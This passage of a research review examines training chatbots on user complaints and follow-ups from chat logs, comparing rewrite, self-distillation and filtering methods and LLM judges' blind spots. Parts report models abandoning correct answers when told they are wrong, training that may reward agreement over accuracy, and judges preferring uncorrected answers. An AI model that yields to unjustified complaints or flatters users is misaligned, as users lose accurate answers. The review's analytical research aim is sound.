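| Answer from scratch beats original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite guided by complaint beats answer from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Chatbot's own next answer beats its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

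Even when the reward model was given the user's complaint, it scored the answers written from scratch slightly higher than the rewrites. When it was given only the request, it scored them much higher. This is partly expected, because a rewrite follows wishes the user had not yet expressed. But the model being trained also sees only the request, and it has to learn to produce the rewrite from that. This does no harm if the complaint repeats something in the request, such as Tuesday. If the complaint had added that only the third floor would lose water, the example would teach the model to make up details that the request doesn't contain.

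By the measure in the last row, ranking a chatbot's second attempt above its first would be wrong for about 42 percent of the LMSYS preference pairs and 26 percent of the WildChat ones. These figures cover requests that drew any kind of negative feedback, so the rates for rephrasings alone may differ.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate 20,000 new answers of each kind. They also included answers to random requests, to check whether criticised requests are especially useful for training. GPT-4 scored the results, and each score is an average over five training runs.

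| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, criticised requests, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, criticised requests, with complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
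| WildChat, criticised requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, criticised requests, with complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On the short questions of MT-Bench, using the complaint raised the score in three of the four pairings of model and log and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered the score in all four, and Vicuna ended up below its untrained score. The worst case was Mistral with WildChat data, which scored 56.2 after training on random requests answered from scratch and 31.8 after training on rewrites guided by complaints. About 20 points of that 24-point drop come from using the complaint, and the rest come from the choice of requests.

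Choosing requests whose answers users had criticised did not reliably help either. It raised Vicuna's MT-Bench scores but lowered Mistral's, and randomly chosen requests did at least as well on WildBench. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which requires no user feedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that repairing specific failures may help with easy questions but not with hard ones. They also suggest that WildBench requests, which average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, are specific enough that a model should simply follow them. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes would then do worse. This second explanation also fits the reward model's preferences, though Liu and colleagues did not test it directly. Other researchers have since argued that evaluations of this kind understate the benefit.

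### Rewrites and rewards based on the user's history

Jin and colleagues had more success with rewritten answers, but they filtered them heavily and trained on pairs of answers instead of imitating the better one. By their count, users tried again with some feedback in 26.5 percent of all user messages in WildChat, or a little over a third of follow-ups. For each of these, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise the answer using the follow-up, then used DPO to train the same model to prefer the revision.

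The model also received a persona, a short summary of what the user seemed to like, based on their earlier conversations. The training was therefore meant to teach the model what this kind of user wants, rather than change its answers for everyone.

To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. This weakens the link to real feedback, because the users were reacting to ChatGPT, and their complaints could refer to faults that Llama's answers didn't have.

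Their second method also covers requests with no follow-up. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. The user's reactions affect this method only through the persona.

To test both methods, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model summarised each user's preferences from the earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one. The first column of results gives the share of comparisons in which o3 chose the new answer.

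| Training | Wins over ChatGPT's answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Guided rewrites gained 19.5 points in the first column. Rewriting from scratch, without the failed answer or the follow-up, accounts for 13.8 of those points, and the follow-up added the other 5.7. On the two standard benchmarks, the follow-up added about one point or less. The pattern for personas is similar, which makes sense because benchmark questions have no user whose tastes could matter.

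Ten people also compared 50 answers each and preferred both trained models to the untrained one in more than 70 percent of cases. They did not compare guided rewrites with rewrites from scratch, so their preferences don't show how much the follow-ups contributed.

Jin and colleagues report that guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones with the quality filter, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. These figures differ slightly from their main results, but the discrepancy is far too small to explain the filter's effect. A reward model did much of the filtering, so the method still relies on a separate judge of quality to select which users' feedback to trust.

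Another experiment used maths, where an answer is right or wrong. Simulated users pointed out a faulty step in each of 10,000 solutions without correcting it, and Llama revised the solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. Human annotators had already located the errors, so the simulated users were much more reliable than real ones. The experiment also didn't compare these revisions with revisions made without the hint.

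### Scoring each token with hindsight

SDPO, a method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, compares the probability of each token in the old answer with and without the user's follow-up in the input, so it doesn't require writing a new answer. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if it had information that is missing from its input.

The model sees the conversation x either on its own or with the follow-up o and a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer. The score of each token is

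score = log p(token given x and o) − log p(token given x)

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens of the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, in proportion to the score.

In the example where the user wanted only YES or NO, the scores might look like this, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability given x | Probability given x and o | Score |
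|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The comma is penalised most because the answer should have ended after "YES". After "YES, water is", "wet" is the obvious next word whatever the user wanted, so its score stays near zero. Lowering the probability of the comma makes the alternatives more likely, including ending the answer there. A label that marked the whole answer as bad would also have penalised the correct "YES".

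An irrelevant follow-up, such as a multiplication problem typed after a request for an email, changes little because the two probabilities are about the same and their logarithms cancel. But when a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" had large negative scores.

A complaint that doesn't say what was wrong is probably less useful to the method. The complete old answer never comes before o in the model's input, so "That's still wrong" gives little information about what to change, while "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday" contains the correction.

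### Results on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that had follow-ups. Strictly speaking, the method requires answers written by the model being trained, but GPT models wrote the answers in these conversations, so this version is only an approximation.

The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The Arena-Hard column covers difficult maths and coding requests.

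| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned only | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained with DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

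Most of the changes are small, and they come without margins of error. Qwen3-8B's gain on IFEval amounts to about six of the 541 prompts. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 is the clearest, but that model also got slightly worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models may be less able to interpret follow-ups.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on GPT's logged answers cut its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9, so these gains don't come from imitating those answers, the main alternative explanation for many results with public logs. This doesn't show that the users' particular words mattered. Testing that would require another run with follow-ups shuffled between conversations.

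### Maximising the user's own reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward r(x, y) of the user in the conversation, up to a normalising term. This reward is how much that user values answer y to request x.

The proof assumes that the user's choice of follow-up depends on its reward. Given the answer, each possible o has a probability proportional to p(o given x) × exp(r(x, y, o)), and r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the follow-ups the user might send. It also assumes that a model shown o updates its beliefs about the answer by Bayes' rule, so that p(y given x and o) is proportional to p(y given x) × p(o given x and y). Averaged over possible follow-ups, the score of a whole answer is then

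log p(y given x and o) − log p(y given x) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the follow-ups that are usual after x.

The normalising term depends on the answer, so the highest-scoring answer is not always the one with the highest reward. For example, if every follow-up to an answer had a reward of 5, r and log Z would both be 5 and the score would be 0, however much the user liked the answer.

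The assumption about Bayes' rule also fits complaints poorly. "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday" is strong evidence that the notice said Thursday, so under Bayes' rule the message should make such a notice more probable. SDPO relies on the model treating it as less probable, which the model does because it is prompted to use the message as guidance. The proposition is better read as an analogy than as an explanation of why the method works. Even if it held, it would guarantee only what the interacting user wants, which could be agreement instead of accuracy.

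### Copying style instead of substance

Several 2026 papers found that self-distillation can change a model's phrasing more than its accuracy. They used maths problems and information other than users' messages, but the scores work the same way.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on its own solutions to 282 problems. In one version, the model with hindsight received a correct reference solution. In another, it received a critique that repeated the correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty ones. Average accuracy on 30 test problems was 30.6 percent with reference solutions and 35.8 percent with critiques. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test was small and they used the test problems themselves to pick the best checkpoint for each measure.

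The token scores suggest a likely cause. When the model was given a reference solution, nearly every token got a negative score even if the model's own solution was correct, because the reference used different wording and notation. When it was given a critique instead, the negative scores clustered at the error. But they spread out again if the model was told a step was correct without the step being repeated. Chatbot users seldom repeat the parts of an answer they liked, so their corrections may also cause some scattered negative scores. A user who pastes in their own complete notice probably causes more of them than one who only corrects the day.

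*RLCSD* (2026) calls the same problem style drift and argues that it can also affect models that learn from a separate teacher. When the teacher's style was far from the student's, the training signal fell mostly on how to phrase the next step. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a more severe failure. SDPO suppressed words such as "wait" and "hmm", which models use when they reconsider, and Qwen3-8B-Base's maths score fell to zero within 20 training steps. That model had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Qwen3-4B's small loss on hard prompts might have a similar cause, but nobody has shown that it does.

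### Corrections for everyone and personal taste

A relevant follow-up isn't always a reason to change the model for everyone. When a user asks for a formal email, SDPO makes "Hey" less likely in later emails to anyone. If the user likes the water notice and asks for it as a poem, SDPO would still make ordinary prose less likely.

Users differ in the kinds of answers they prefer. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. The model classified 50 percent as preferring full answers and 36 percent as preferring concise ones. It also classified 60 percent as preferring expert-level answers and 24 percent as preferring answers for beginners. Moving the default in either direction would therefore make it less appealing to a large minority.

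Training a separate copy of the model for each user avoids this conflict. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reactions of a simulated user who liked short, casual, simple answers. After 50 interactions, a judge with that user's tastes preferred the trained model more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted. The judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so these results show how fast the style changed but not whether the answers stayed correct.

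Li and colleagues instead separate the two kinds of feedback in a single system, SLIFT, which labels each part of a follow-up as a "Fix", a "Spec" or a "Null". A Fix is something the original request requires, such as the right day in the notice. A Spec is an optional refinement, such as a friendlier tone, and a Null gives no usable direction. Qwen3-8B labeled 19 percent of the parts in a WildChat-based dataset as Fixes, 43 percent as Specs and 38 percent as Nulls.

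SLIFT trains two adapters, small sets of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. The Generalist learns by self-distillation, but its hindsight contains only the Fixes. An extra term in its loss keeps its behaviour close to the original model's. The Specialist reads each new request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement, which the Generalist makes. It uses the Specs to learn when a refinement is appropriate.

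Li and colleagues trained Ministral3-14B on 15,000 pieces of real feedback and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Generalist only, Specs discarded | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Generalist only, Fixes and Specs together | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Generalist and Specialist | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Both, without examples of leaving an answer alone | 57.6 | 64.1 |

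The complete system did best, mostly because the Specialist reviewed the answers and changed about one in eight. Some of that gain may be the ordinary benefit of revising an answer. When the Specialist had no examples of restraint, its IFEval score fell by 12 points, presumably because it made unwanted changes to answers that already followed the instructions. Mixing taste into the default behaviour did no visible harm. Adding the Specs to the Generalist's training was slightly better than discarding them, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

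*Learning What to Keep* (2026) distinguishes preferences that carry over to later requests, such as wanting shorter answers, from requirements of a single request, such as a missing detail. It simulates feedback that mixes the two and uses fixed rules to record which is which, so researchers can check whether a system keeps only the reusable preferences. For example, if a user complains that a water shutoff notice is too long and leaves out the day, the preference for short notices may last, but the day matters only for that notice.

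### Filtering the logs first

How much filtering matters depends on how the training method handles useless messages. In SDPO, a useless message produces scores near zero, so the training data can include many of them without much harm. When Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the WildFeedback conversations with random ones from WildChat, Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 49.3 to 50.7, though its score on hard prompts fell by 0.6 points. A rewriting method turns every message, useful or not, into a full training example, which may be why Jin and colleagues gained so little without a filter.

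*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter based on whether the model could have predicted the feedback. The system, UNO, turns each user's feedback into short rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical language", and discards conversations that yield none. The model revises its answer to follow the rules, and the original and revised answers form a preference pair. UNO then groups similar requests and rules. The model predicts the rules from each request alone, and the average distance between the predicted and actual rules is the group's "cognitive gap".

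If the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter on the group's preference pairs and keeps it only if a judge finds that its answers follow the rules better. If the gap is large or the adapter fails, UNO trains a critic to predict what users would object to. The model drafts an answer, reads the critic's comments and revises. Bad feedback then affects the critic's comments instead of the weights used to write every answer.

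The reasoning is that noise rarely matches what the model expects. Suppose 60 percent of feedback is sound, and sound feedback is five times as likely as noise to have a small gap. Noise then makes up 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 5), or about 12 percent, of small-gap feedback, compared with 40 percent of all feedback. For large gaps, Wang and colleagues assume that the model can't distinguish noise from valuable new knowledge. The approach can miss bad feedback that is predictable. If users regularly object to being contradicted, a model can learn to expect those objections, which would then pass the filter.

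Plain training on UNO's preference pairs gave erratic results on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, the model phi-4 scored 46.5 before training, 32.6 after DPO and 39.0 after imitating the better answers. It scored 52.6 with the complete UNO system. UNO also did best on real WildChat feedback, but it takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer on average because some requests need a draft, a critique and a revision.

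Results with simulated users probably overstate how well all these systems work. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, supported by the answer, specific and possible to act on. The simulated feedback in MemoryBench met all four conditions in 97.0 percent of tasks, compared with 50.4 percent in the real data. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap.

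A strict filter also leaves less to learn from, which may be why the shopping model in the year-long simulation declined even with the most careful judge of customers' reactions. Kongsilp had set an earlier judge to abstain unless it was confident, aiming for it to misread no more than 3 percent of negative reactions as approval. It judged only 30 percent of the reactions in its test data. When Kongsilp retrained it without one type of task and tested it on that type, the error rate reached 8.1 percent for booking and ordering, the type most similar to shopping. Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts strongly predicted a worse final result (rank correlation −0.81).

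## Controlled tests with deliberately inserted errors, and the dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that user feedback is a noisy training signal, because adding users' complaints to the training data improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another. In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints do help a model correct its answers, but that LLM judges often fail to detect the corrections. If they are right, researchers may be discarding useful data because their evaluations are faulty.

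### Breaking good answers on purpose

It is often unclear from a chat log whether a complaint was justified or whether a revision fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore put known errors into good answers. Researchers had already used this technique to test LLM judges, and *MAWILE* (2026) lists several examples.

The researchers took 500 hard requests, such as programming and maths problems, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, along with answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, made four damaged copies of each answer. The first swapped a cause and its effect. The second left out an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive accounts. The third replaced a name, number or software library with a similar but wrong one. The fourth reversed a piece of logic, for example by swapping "less than" and "greater than". In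 a sample of 64 of the 2,000 damaged answers, annotators confirmed that 92 percent were wrong.

Gemini also wrote three short complaints about each error. The most detailed gave the fix ("You forgot to import json"), the next described only the problem ("Seems like a step is missing"), and the vaguest was little more than "Wrong."

Two models, the large Gemini-3-Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised the damaged answers with and without a complaint. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was given the correct fix and checked whether each revision had made it. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa 0.81).

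| Complaint given to the model | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For the small model, the paper's text gives different figures, 77.9 percent with the fix and 42.7 percent without a complaint. The table's figures are more likely to be right because they match the averages for the four kinds of error. But they may still slightly overstate the gain. The small model fixed the error only with the complaint in 574 of 2,000 cases (28.7 percent), and the gap between the two rates can't be larger than that unless some cases are missing.

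More specific complaints helped more, but about a third of each model's gain came from just learning that the answer was wrong. Without a complaint, the models were told to improve the answer but not that it contained an error. Each of the vaguer complaints was tested on only 400 cases, so the large model's gain of 3.4 points from "Wrong" could be chance. The large model even seemed worse at fixing swapped causes and effects when told "Wrong" (79.6 percent, compared with 84.8 percent without a complaint).

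Some of the benefit may come from solving the problem again rather than from using the complaint. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that strong models often corrected a mistake even when the feedback was generic or irrelevant. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test irrelevant complaints, which would have shown how much a complaint's content mattered.

### A thousand real complaints

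Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 complaints from ShareLM, a collection of public chat logs. They used only complaints that Gemini-3-Flash judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. This filter excluded slightly more than half of the complaints their software had found. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, marked 86 percent correct and 7 percent incorrect, and did not know the subject well enough to judge the rest.

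The large model resolved 89 percent of the complaints when it saw them and 70 percent when it didn't. For the small model, the figures were 53 percent and 26 percent. A complaint counted as resolved if the revision did what the complaint asked, which favors a model that has read it. If someone complains that a water shutoff notice should mention the boiler, a revision written without that complaint will probably fail the test, even if it is good.

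This advantage can be especially large for creative writing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also damaged answers to 250 creative requests, but left these out of their main results because annotators found that about 41 percent of a small sample were still acceptable. The combined results imply that the large model "fixed" about 99 percent of the creative answers with the complaint and 59 percent without it. This gap of about 40 points is more than four times the gap for the hard problems, even though many of the creative answers were already acceptable. A model seems to score well on this measure by doing what the complaint says, whether or not that improves the answer.

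Human annotators also often disagreed with the software about which real complaints a revision had resolved. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, compared with an average of 0.80 between people grading the accuracy of answers in *Judge's Verdict* (2025). Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For example, if the software and the annotators each counted 60 percent of revisions as successful, they would agree 52 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 64 percent of the time. This check used only 63 revisions, so the true kappa could be from about 0 to 0.5.

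The real conversations therefore suggest that models can often follow users' complaints, but they are weak evidence that doing so improves answers for other people.

### Judges that choose the uncorrected answer

Gemini-3.1-Pro also chose the better of the two revisions of each answer, this time seeing the conversation but not the complaint. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the revision guided by the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. The remaining comparisons were ties.

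| Test | All cases: chose revision with complaint | All cases: chose revision without | Only the first fixed the problem: chose it | Only the first fixed the problem: chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model | 27.2% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 39.0% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 51.2% | 34.3% | 80.8% | 17.3% |
| Real complaints, large model | 32.5% | 55.4% | 34.0% | 62.8% |
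| Real complaints, small model | 35.0% | 51.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% |

The strongest evidence against the judge comes from the 205 inserted errors that the large model fixed only with the complaint. In 39 percent of them, the judge chose the revision that still contained the error. The results for all cases don't prove that the judge was wrong, because the large model usually fixed inserted errors without the complaint, so the judge was often choosing between two correct answers.

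The judge could usually recognise these errors in a simpler comparison. When it compared each original answer with its nearly identical damaged copy, it chose the original 97 to 99 percent of the time. Even if all its failures in that test involved the 205 hard cases, it would still have been right in more than three-quarters of those cases. *C2-Faith* (2026) similarly found that LLM judges caught most errors inserted into chains of reasoning, and that the few errors every judge missed were mostly plausible changes of wording.

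Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model is bad at judging the same problems it is bad at fixing. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected one 87.7 percent of the time if it could fix that error without help, but 72.2 percent of the time if it needed the complaint to fix it. However, errors that are hard to fix may be hard for any judge to notice. The suggestion also doesn't explain why the judge did so well with the nearly identical answers.

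More likely, other differences between the two rewritten answers distract the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made with the complaint changed more of the content, while those made without it changed relatively more of the style. They then revised the large model's uncorrected answers a second time. The versions revised with the complaint beat the once-revised answers by 51.0 to 37.6 percent, but lost by 57.3 to 28.9 percent to versions revised twice without it. In the 123 cases where only the version with the complaint fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34.2 percent of the time.

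The problem also depends on which model writes the answers. In a smaller test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same judge chose the corrected revision 95.2 percent of the time. This fits the idea that judges do better when they are much stronger than the model they judge, but the models also come from different companies and may write in different styles.

The figures of 34 and 54 percent for real complaints are the most striking but the least reliable. They assume that the software correctly identified which revision had fixed the problem, and the low kappa makes that doubtful. When a complaint asks for something the original request didn't require, a judge may be right to prefer the other answer. No human checked the judge's choices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found such comparisons too hard for annotators because the answers were long and often specialised. The annotators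 also couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new errors.

Giving the judge more information might help more than using a stronger judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges on whether answers were consistent with a source text. When the judges saw only the answer, their balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. With the source, it rose to 0.78 to 0.80, so the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

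For inserted errors, the judge could see the intact answer as a reference. This would suit maths problems with a single correct result, but could mislead when many answers are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct summary of a news article as well as the article itself, the judges lost most of the precision that the article had added. Showing the judge the complaint would again favour the revision that followed it.

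### When the complaint is wrong

The simulated complaints were all meant to be about real errors. Real users also complain about correct answers, and a model that accepts those complaints will make its answers worse.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by telling models that their answers to chemistry problems were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22 to 32 percent of their correct answers and fixed only about 6 percent of their wrong ones. At these rates, complaints improve accuracy only if at least about four in five are justified. The models were specialised and rarely found the right answer on a second attempt, so the threshold should be lower for a model as capable as Gemini.

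Kumar and colleagues found a similar imbalance with feedback from an LLM judge. A model's answers initially met 84 percent of the constraints in a set of instructions, and 87 percent after the model was simply told to revise. Compared with that simple request, an accurate list of failures raised the figure by 3 points, to 90 percent, while feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered it by 17 points, to 70 percent.

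Models also seem easier to mislead than to correct when feedback comes from several sources at once. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), unanimous wrong answers from peers raised the rate of harmful revisions from 15.6 to 62.9 percent, while unanimous correct answers raised the rate of helpful revisions only from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

### What survives of each side's case

Don-Yehiya and colleagues show convincingly that an accurate, specific complaint helps a model fix an answer. They also show that an LLM judge can miss such fixes, especially when it compares two polished answers from a strong model. They did no training, so they don't show that these missed fixes are why training on complaints gave poor results.

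Their comparison does reveal a weakness in the earlier one. They had the models revise the same damaged answer with and without the complaint, whereas Liu and colleagues compared a rewrite of the failed answer with an answer written from scratch. Some of the rewrites in Liu and colleagues' study may have been worse because they kept too much of a weak original, rather than because the complaint was unhelpful.

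Biased judging may also have lowered the scores of the models Liu and colleagues trained, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, yet training with complaints hurt scores only on WildBench. To explain this, a bias against complaint-driven improvements would have to be much stronger on WildBench's longer requests. Liu and colleagues also used WildBench's own judging instructions to score the Vicuna models trained with WildChat data. The model trained with complaints scored 0.1, and the one trained on new answers to the same requests scored 4.8. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the wording of the instructions, but it could still reflect a bias common to LLM judges.

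Tests that need no LLM judge offer a little support for training on real follow-ups. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method slightly improved Qwen3-8B's scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro. But they did not train a comparison model on follow-ups from other conversations, so the users' actual words may not have caused the improvement.

Liu and colleagues are still right that feedback taken directly from chat logs is noisy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded more than half of the feedback they found before testing whether the rest helped. They did find that some complaints are useful and that models can learn from them. But a trainer still has to separate those complaints from the noise, and the software that finds feedback makes mistakes. No one has shown that training on the useful complaints produces a better model than training on a strong model's answers.

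### An experiment that would decide the rest

A relatively easy first step would be to check the 205 inserted errors that the large model fixed only with the help of the complaint. Annotators would know where each error was, and could run the code or verify the maths in both revisions. This would show how often the judge actually chose a worse answer, and whether the corrected revisions had introduced new errors.

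Settling the dispute over training would require real complaints about answers that can be tested objectively, such as code, maths and instructions with checkable constraints. Researchers could then establish whether each complaint was justified without asking an LLM judge. They would have one model revise the failed answers in four ways:

- with the user's own complaint
- with a complaint from an unrelated conversation
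- with only the statement that the answer is wrong
- with no complaint

They would train a separate copy of the same chatbot on each set of revisions, using the same requests and repeating each run several times. A fifth copy would learn only from answers that passed the tests, just as Kongsilp included a shopping model that learned from true outcomes. Repeating the comparison with and without a relevance filter would show how much the noise matters.

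The researchers would then test every copy on new requests. If accuracy is around 80 percent, they would need roughly 2,800 questions per copy to reliably detect a 3-point difference, or fewer if all the copies answer the same questions. IFEval has 541 prompts, which is too few.

If training on users' own complaints made the chatbot more accurate than training on unrelated complaints or none, Don-Yehiya and colleagues would be right that these complaints are useful for training. If accuracy improved only with the filter, the noise that Liu and colleagues describe would be the main obstacle. LLM judges should also score the answers, because a gain in the objective tests but not in the judges' scores would confirm that the judges miss the benefit.

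Emails and essays have no objective test, so people would have to compare the revisions without knowing which one used the complaint. A larger panel of LLM judges is not a good substitute, since judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier judges provided about as much evidence on one benchmark as two independent judges would, and adding five open-weight judges raised the equivalent to only about four.

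## What the users who stay silent do to the data

All these methods learn from people who react. Other users' silence may distort the data, depending on why they are silent. *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), a paper on recommending items from people's ratings, describes the three standard cases. Ratings are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to the data. They are missing at random if their absence depends only on things the system has recorded, such as the topic. They are not missing at random if their absence depends on the unrecorded opinion itself. Complaints about chatbots are almost certainly in the last group, because dissatisfied users have more reason to write.

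### How a worse chatbot can draw fewer complaints

Let b be the share of answers that are bad and c the chance that a user complains after a bad answer. Let f be the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the log shows a complaint after a good answer, because either the user or the detection software made a mistake. Then

complaint rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

The log shows only the complaint rate. Suppose every logged complaint comes from a dissatisfied user. Version A of a chatbot fails 20 percent of the time, and 30 percent of its dissatisfied users complain. Version B fails 30 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of its dissatisfied users complain. Users then complain about 6 percent of A's answers and 3 percent of B's, so B looks twice as good.

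A complaint rate of 6 percent would also fit a chatbot that fails 6 percent of the time and whose users complain about every failure, or one that fails 60 percent of the time and whose users complain about a tenth of the failures. If users never complain about good answers, the log shows only that at least 6 percent of answers were bad. If 2 percent of good answers also draw complaints, the complaint rates become 7.6 percent for A and 4.4 percent for B, and the ranking is still wrong.

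Randomly assigning users to the two versions solves part of the problem, because it evens out how reluctant the two groups are to complain. But B's mistakes may also be harder for any user to notice, and random assignment doesn't correct for that.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that counting approval as well as complaints still doesn't reveal the share of good answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks give two numbers, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 5 percent of answers get a thumbs-up and 10 percent get a thumbs-down. This could happen if 80 percent of answers are good, and 6.25 percent of satisfied users and 50 percent of dissatisfied users click. It could also happen if only 20 percent are good and the response rates are 25 and 12.5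 percent.

### Leaving, and not noticing

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Many rephrased the request, but they also started new chats, switched to another chatbot, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it by hand. One said they stopped giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Several of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback when the interface helped them express it, so a redesign can change the complaint rate even if the answers stay the same.

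Surveys of ordinary customers also find that many stay silent. SHRM's *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, a vendor's press release, reports that 29 percent of consumers tell the company about a bad experience and 30 percent tell nobody. The *2020 Rage Study* (2020) suggests a reason, since 58 percent of the people who complained said they got nothing for it. These percentages won't carry over to chatbots, where complaining takes seconds, but chatbot users are probably also less likely to complain when it gets them nothing. A chatbot that fixes its mistakes when told about them may therefore draw more complaints than one that repeats them.

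Other users stay silent because they think the answer is right. Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in WildChat that users had not visibly reacted to, and one common type was a wrong answer that the chatbot gave confidently and the user accepted. Among the ten most common subjects, software development, where users can run the code, had the strongest association with visible failures. Creative writing was more closely associated with answers that missed the user's goal without the user saying so. A model trained on complaints would therefore learn more about its mistakes in code than in stories.

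Users who know they are dissatisfied don't always show it in writing. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could detect dissatisfaction from users' messages, using the users' own reports as labels. In the English data, 17.8 percent of the labels were negative. The test measured average precision over all levels of recall, so random guessing would score about 17.8 percent and a perfect detector 100. The best models scored up to 15 points above guessing, or about 33 percent.

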